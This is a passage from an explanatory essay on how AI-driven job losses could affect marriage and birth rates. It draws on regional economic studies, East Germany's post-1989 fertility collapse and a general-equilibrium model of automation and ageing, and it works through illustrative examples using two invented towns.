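Suppose AI eliminates 6% of the jobs in Weldon and 2% in Marlow, the invented towns from the earlier example of robot exposure, and that a town's married share falls by half a percentage point for each 1% of jobs lost. Suppose also that AI makes goods cheaper everywhere, and that the government taxes AI companies and sends everyone a yearly payment. The cheaper goods and the payments together raise the married share by 3 points in both towns.

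In a second country, women held most of the lost jobs. Each 1% of jobs lost raises a town's births by 0.5 per 1,000 women, because the women give up less pay by having a child. But people in both towns now fear for their future, which lowers births by 4 per 1,000 women.

| | Weldon | Marlow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| **First country: married share (points)** | | | |
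| Effect of local job losses | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Effect on the whole country | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| **Second country: births per 1,000 women** | | | |
| Effect of local job losses | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Effect on the whole country | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | −1 | −3 | −2 |

In the first country, Weldon loses 4% more of its jobs than Marlow, and its marriage rate ends up 2 points lower. A researcher correctly finds a difference of half a point for each 1% of jobs lost. Multiplying that by the average job loss of 4% gives a national fall of 2 points, but marriage actually rises by 1 point. In the second country, the same steps give a rise of 2 births per 1,000 women, but births actually fall by 2.

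In symbols, if town *i* loses a share *x*ᵢ of its jobs and the country loses a share *X*, the town's marriage or birth rate changes by *βx*ᵢ + *γX*. Comparing towns reveals *β*, but the national effect is *β* + *γ*. The comparison can't measure *γ* because *X* is the same for every town. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The year effects in the American study of robots and families remove *γ* in the same way.

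National income, prices, interest rates, taxes and transfers all belong to *γ*. Fear of AI does too, because far more young Americans worry about AI than have lost a job to it. If this fear delays births equally in towns with many job losses and towns with few, comparing the towns will show no effect.

Norms are another influence that towns share, and Kearney and Levine attribute the long decline in births largely to them. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, blames modern life more generally, because it makes having no children easier and having a third child harder. AI could strengthen or weaken such influences without the effect showing up in a comparison of towns.

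Some methods can recover part of the national effect. For jobs, Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model, which nearly halved their estimate of the losses from robots. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) relies less on a model. If a shock always hits Weldon three times as hard as Marlow, researchers can infer when it struck by finding when the two towns diverged in that proportion. They can then look at what happened nationally at those times.

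Their results show that the method needs a lot of data. With yearly figures for American states, it revealed little about the national effect of government spending. Quarterly figures for counties were enough to show that stock-market wealth had a large effect on national employment. Most studies of marriage use data from every year or every ten years, so the method would probably work better for births, which American authorities record monthly.

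Local estimates also include knock-on effects, such as shops that close when factory workers stop spending. In *What Do We Learn From Cross-Regional Empirical Estimates in Macroeconomics?*, Guren, McKay and colleagues propose dividing a regional estimate by the strength of these local effects. If a town loses 30 marriages after a closure, and every 10 factory jobs lost lead to 5 more losses elsewhere in town, the direct effect is 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 marriages. A national shock would have different knock-on effects. Towns would also lose customers from other towns, but a central bank could cut interest rates, which it can't do for one town.

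### East Germany after 1989

By 1993, after communism ended in East Germany, employment had fallen by up to 75% in farming, manufacturing and mining, and by more than 80% in textiles and clothing. The total fertility rate fell from 1.7 in 1989 to 0.7 in 1994, according to *Permanent changes in the wage structure and the East German fertility crisis* (2014).

Liepmann (2018), in *The Impact of a Negative Labor Demand Shock On Fertility*, followed 4,234 East German women from 1991 to 2007, including those who moved west. The East German state had limited people's choice of job, and nobody had chosen an industry with reunification in mind. Liepmann measured how hard reunification hit each of 48 industries by how far the industry's size in East Germany in 1989 differed from its size in West Germany. Liepmann compared women in badly hit industries such as textiles with women in services such as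 cleaning, which were hurt much less.

In the early 1990s, the women from badly hit industries were 7 percentage points more likely to be unemployed at some time in a given year. They were also more likely to have a baby, by about 0.5 points a year in 1991–94 and 0.8 in 1995–99, when the average chance was about 4%. From 1991 to 2007 they had 0.05 more children each, compared with an average of 0.52. Women without children mostly just started having them earlier, while the rise in second and later births lasted.

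The comparison between industries gives a small positive effect on births in a place where the birth rate had collapsed. Liepmann's explanation is that women who still had good jobs were reluctant to risk them by having a child. In a broad AI shock, some of the largest falls in births could also be among people who keep their jobs.

Births rose after the Danish import shock but fell after plant closures in Austria and Finland, and Liepmann's results may help explain why. In East Germany, as in Denmark, women in a shrinking industry had more children than others. This supports the idea that women have less reason to delay having children when their whole industry has shrunk, which is also how Liepmann explains the difference.

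East Germany can't show how much of the collapse came from lost work, because the political system, wages, childcare and opportunities to travel and study all changed at the same time. Liepmann calls the fall in demand for labour a major cause but doesn't attribute the decline to it alone. The 2014 study stresses that education and experience began to pay much more, which gave women a reason to build a career first. AI might instead reduce those rewards for beginners if it replaces the knowledge that degrees teach.

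### How broad displacement differs from a factory closure

When one partner loses a job, the other can work more. If AI displaced 10% of workers in two-earner couples at random, 1% of those couples would lose both incomes. If 30% of the displaced workers had a partner who was also displaced, 3% would. Partners with similar jobs are more likely to be displaced together.

A fall in both partners' pay can also reduce births where a fall in the woman's pay alone would raise them. In the earlier formula for the opportunity cost of children, a couple has 1.87 children if the man's full earnings are $40,000 and the woman's are $30,000. They have 2.00 if only her pay falls by a third, and 1.56 if his falls by a third as well.

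Workers displaced in the past also had other jobs to move to. Danish men made up their lost pay in jobs outside the textile industry, young women who might have become telephone operators became secretaries, and American service jobs grew after robots spread. If AI improves at many occupations at once, retraining is riskier because the next job may disappear too.

The evidence is mixed on whether job losses raise or lower births among graduates. Women with degrees had more children after the Danish import shock and fewer after Finnish plant closures. Liepmann found that the East German shock affected highly skilled women too, and cites research by Arnaud Chevalier and Olivier Marie in which births fell most among older and better-off women. Graduates usually have children later, so they have less time to make up for a delay.

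A recession ends, but a job that AI takes over may not come back. If a couple knew for certain that the job was gone for good, they would gain nothing by waiting. But AI keeps improving, so they may never be certain. The woman in the earlier example waits a year to learn whether her job is safe. If each new generation of AI reopens the question, she may keep waiting until she is too old to have a child.

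Broad displacement would probably also come with growth in output, since firms adopt AI to produce more or spend less. Chinese imports and robots brought such gains, but AI could bring much larger ones. Politics will matter as much as economics in determining whether the gains reach the people who lose work or only those who own AI companies.

### Four cases

The likely effects on families depend mainly on whether men or women lose more work and on whether something replaces their pay.

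| Who loses more work | Lost pay | Marriage | Births | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Not replaced | Falls | Fall, or shift outside marriage | Strongest |
| Men | Replaced | Unclear | Little change | Weak |
| Women | Not replaced | May rise | Could go either way | Studies conflict |
| Women | Replaced | May rise | Rise | Weak, mostly from Denmark |

The evidence is strongest for cases where men lose work and nothing replaces their pay. American marriages and births fell when imports hurt male-dominated industries, and Schaller found lower births when demand for men's work weakened for any reason. German births also fell after imports cut men's pay, but marriage there barely changed. In the United States, robots shifted births from married to unmarried mothers without clearly changing the total. A fall in marriage is more likely in the United States than elsewhere,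 but its size is uncertain everywhere because these studies all compare places or workers within one country.

If AI displaces men from work but their lost pay is replaced, the effects on marriage and births have to be inferred from separate evidence on income and on job loss. Lottery prizes made single men more likely to marry, and Finnish men with decent unemployment benefits had as many children as before. But American husbands without full-time work were more likely to divorce, whatever the family's income. Nobody has studied men who live for decades on a secure income without working.

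Findings on women's job loss differ most when nothing replaces the lost pay. Births rose after import competition in American towns, fell after plant closures in Austria, and did not visibly change when machines replaced telephone operators. The American import estimates support the view that marriage rises when women lose work, and Shenhav's results on women's relative pay support it indirectly.

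Replacing women's lost pay removes the main reason for births to fall. The single women among the Danish textile workers had benefits and leave, and they had more children, though the sample was small. Having their own money also allowed some Swedish wives to end their marriages sooner, so marriage might not rise as much as births.

For the young people whom AI has affected most so far, the cases without income replacement are more realistic, because unemployment benefits usually depend on past pay and employers never hired these people. The closest evidence is the study of American women who faced high unemployment in their early twenties, which found a lasting loss of births. But it used each state's overall unemployment rate, so it can't show whether the women's own job prospects or those of the men around them mattered more.

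### Why some expect AI to lower births

In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, a campaigner for higher birth rates, argues that AI could remove entry-level office jobs, harm men's work more than women's, and offer companions who are always patient and ask for nothing. Hess quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who expects a "double squeeze" on romance from lost earnings and digital distraction. Brad Wilcox, a senior fellow at the institute, predicts that the two together would push marriage and births to new lows.

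Hess's claim about entry-level jobs fits the payroll data, but the claim about men is doubtful. Hess reasons from the loss of factory jobs and the growth of health care, where most workers are women. So far, more of women's work than men's has been exposed to AI, though studies disagree about who has lost more. Robots that can do physical work could change this.

Digital Journal's *Killing the mood* (2026) describes new American studies that, like the iPhone study, link smartphones to falling births. AI companions might add to any such effect or merely replace time people already spend on their phones. The "double squeeze" requires that phones and lost work each do more harm when combined with the other, but studies of phones and of lost work have not tested this.

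Hess also argues from history, noting that birth rates fell after modern contraception, television and the smartphone arrived. Hess points out that the Amish groups with the most children are those that avoid phones completely. These groups are probably also the strictest about religion and family life, so phones may explain little of the difference. AI, unlike contraception, does not directly prevent births.

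### Free time, cheaper housework and higher incomes

Unemployed people have plenty of free time, yet in most European studies they are less likely to have a child. The extra time for children that optimists expect from AI therefore clearly isn't enough on its own to raise birth rates. Time combined with an income looks more promising. However, American lottery winners had no more children in total after five years, though some used the money to stay at home with a baby.

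The effect on marriage and births would depend on how employers cut the work. If AI does a tenth of it, they could dismiss one worker in ten or give everyone a shorter week at the same pay. With the shorter week, everyone would keep their job and both parents would have more time at home. The closest evidence is on working from home, which also makes it easier to combine a job with raising a child, but only slightly increased the number of children women said they would plan to have.

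Automation could also reduce the work of raising children. The AI researchers in the survey Adserà describes expected 28% of unpaid care to be automated within a decade. If that cut the share of a mother's working time that each child takes from 30% to about 22%, the couple in the earlier formula would have 2.24 children instead of 1.87. The gain depends on her having a well-paid job. The time saved is worth about $2,500 per child if she earns $30,000 a year, but only about $840 if she earns $10,000. Automating care would therefore help women least if AI had already made their work obsolete.

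Even that gain may be slow to arrive, since no robot can yet stand in for a babysitter. Hess cites Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make computers do well on reasoning tests than to give them the movement and perception of a one-year-old. Hess is more open to AI matchmaking, and quotes a claim that ChatGPT encourages women to want children, but offers no data on either.

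The most serious argument for a rise in births is that incomes would be higher. Goldin writes that when birth rates rise, it is almost always because economic constraints have eased, as at the end of a downturn or a war. But such rises are rare, and the spikes that followed sudden policy changes, such as Romania's ban on abortion in 1967, seldom lasted. Goldin adds that birth rates often fall because a different kind of constraint eases, as when women gain the freedom to do something else. Growth from AI could ease both kinds at once. The lottery studies suggest that the income itself would add few births.

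### A model of AI, ageing and births

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models the national effects missing from local comparisons. In the model, firms combine workers, ordinary machines and AI. Households choose how much to save and how many children to have, and each child takes about a fifth of a parent's working time. Wages, profits and interest rates adjust until supply matches demand.

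In this model, better AI raises births very slightly. A 1% improvement in AI raises wages by only 0.027%. Longer lives lower births by much more than AI raises them, because people who expect a longer retirement work and save more. A 1% rise in older people's chance of survival lowers births by about 0.2%.

The effect on wages depends on how easily AI can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When the amount of AI rises by 1%, the wage changes by

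(1 − *α* − *ρ*) × *s* %, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to ordinary machines (0.33), and *s* is AI's share of what goes to workers and AI together (0.206). With Yango's choice of *σ* = 2, 10% more AI raises wages by 0.35% and output by 1.4%, so workers earn more but get a smaller share of output. If *σ* is above about 3, more AI lowers wages.

Yango considers a value that high implausible because estimates for ordinary capital run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But ordinary capital mostly does parts of jobs, and AI that can do a whole job may be a much closer substitute for workers. Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce, so the rise in wages is closer to an assumption than a finding.

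Yango credits the rise in births to these higher wages, but the model's own equations point to profits. The household spends a fixed share of its potential earnings and profits on children, and the only cost of a child is the parent's time. If *w* is the full-time wage and *d* the profits the household receives, the number of children works out at about

*n* = 1.77 × (1 + *d*/*w*)

| Full-time wage | Profits received | Children |
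|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $5,100 | 2.00 |
| $44,000 | $5,610 | 2.00 |
| $40,000 | $10,200 | 2.23 |
| $36,000 | $5,100 | 2.02 |
| Any | None | 1.77 |

A raise increases a household's income and the cost of its time in the same proportion, so by itself it does not change births. Births rise only if profits grow faster than wages, and in that case they rise even if wages fall. This is hard to reconcile with Yango's conclusion that births would also fall if AI were a close enough substitute for workers to lower wages.

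The result therefore depends on working-age households owning the firms, as they do in the model. In reality, older and richer people own most shares, and a young couple with none would see no gain. If the model included costs such as food and clothes, wages would matter again, as in the earlier formula, and a fall in both partners' wages would reduce births. The model also has no unemployment, marriage or differences between men and women, so it can't represent a graduate who never finds a first job or a man who seems a risky husband.

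Births also affect automation, because countries with fewer young workers install more robots. Nordqvist (2026), in *Falling birth rates did not reduce total output in historical data*, reports on a study of the past seven decades that linked lower birth rates to faster growth in wages and in output per working-age adult. Total output did not fall significantly, perhaps because firms invested more and used more labour-saving technology. If AI lowered births now, the workforce would not start to shrink for about twenty years. By then AI may be able to do the missing workers' jobs, so a smaller generation might not get the higher wages that scarce labour brought in the past.
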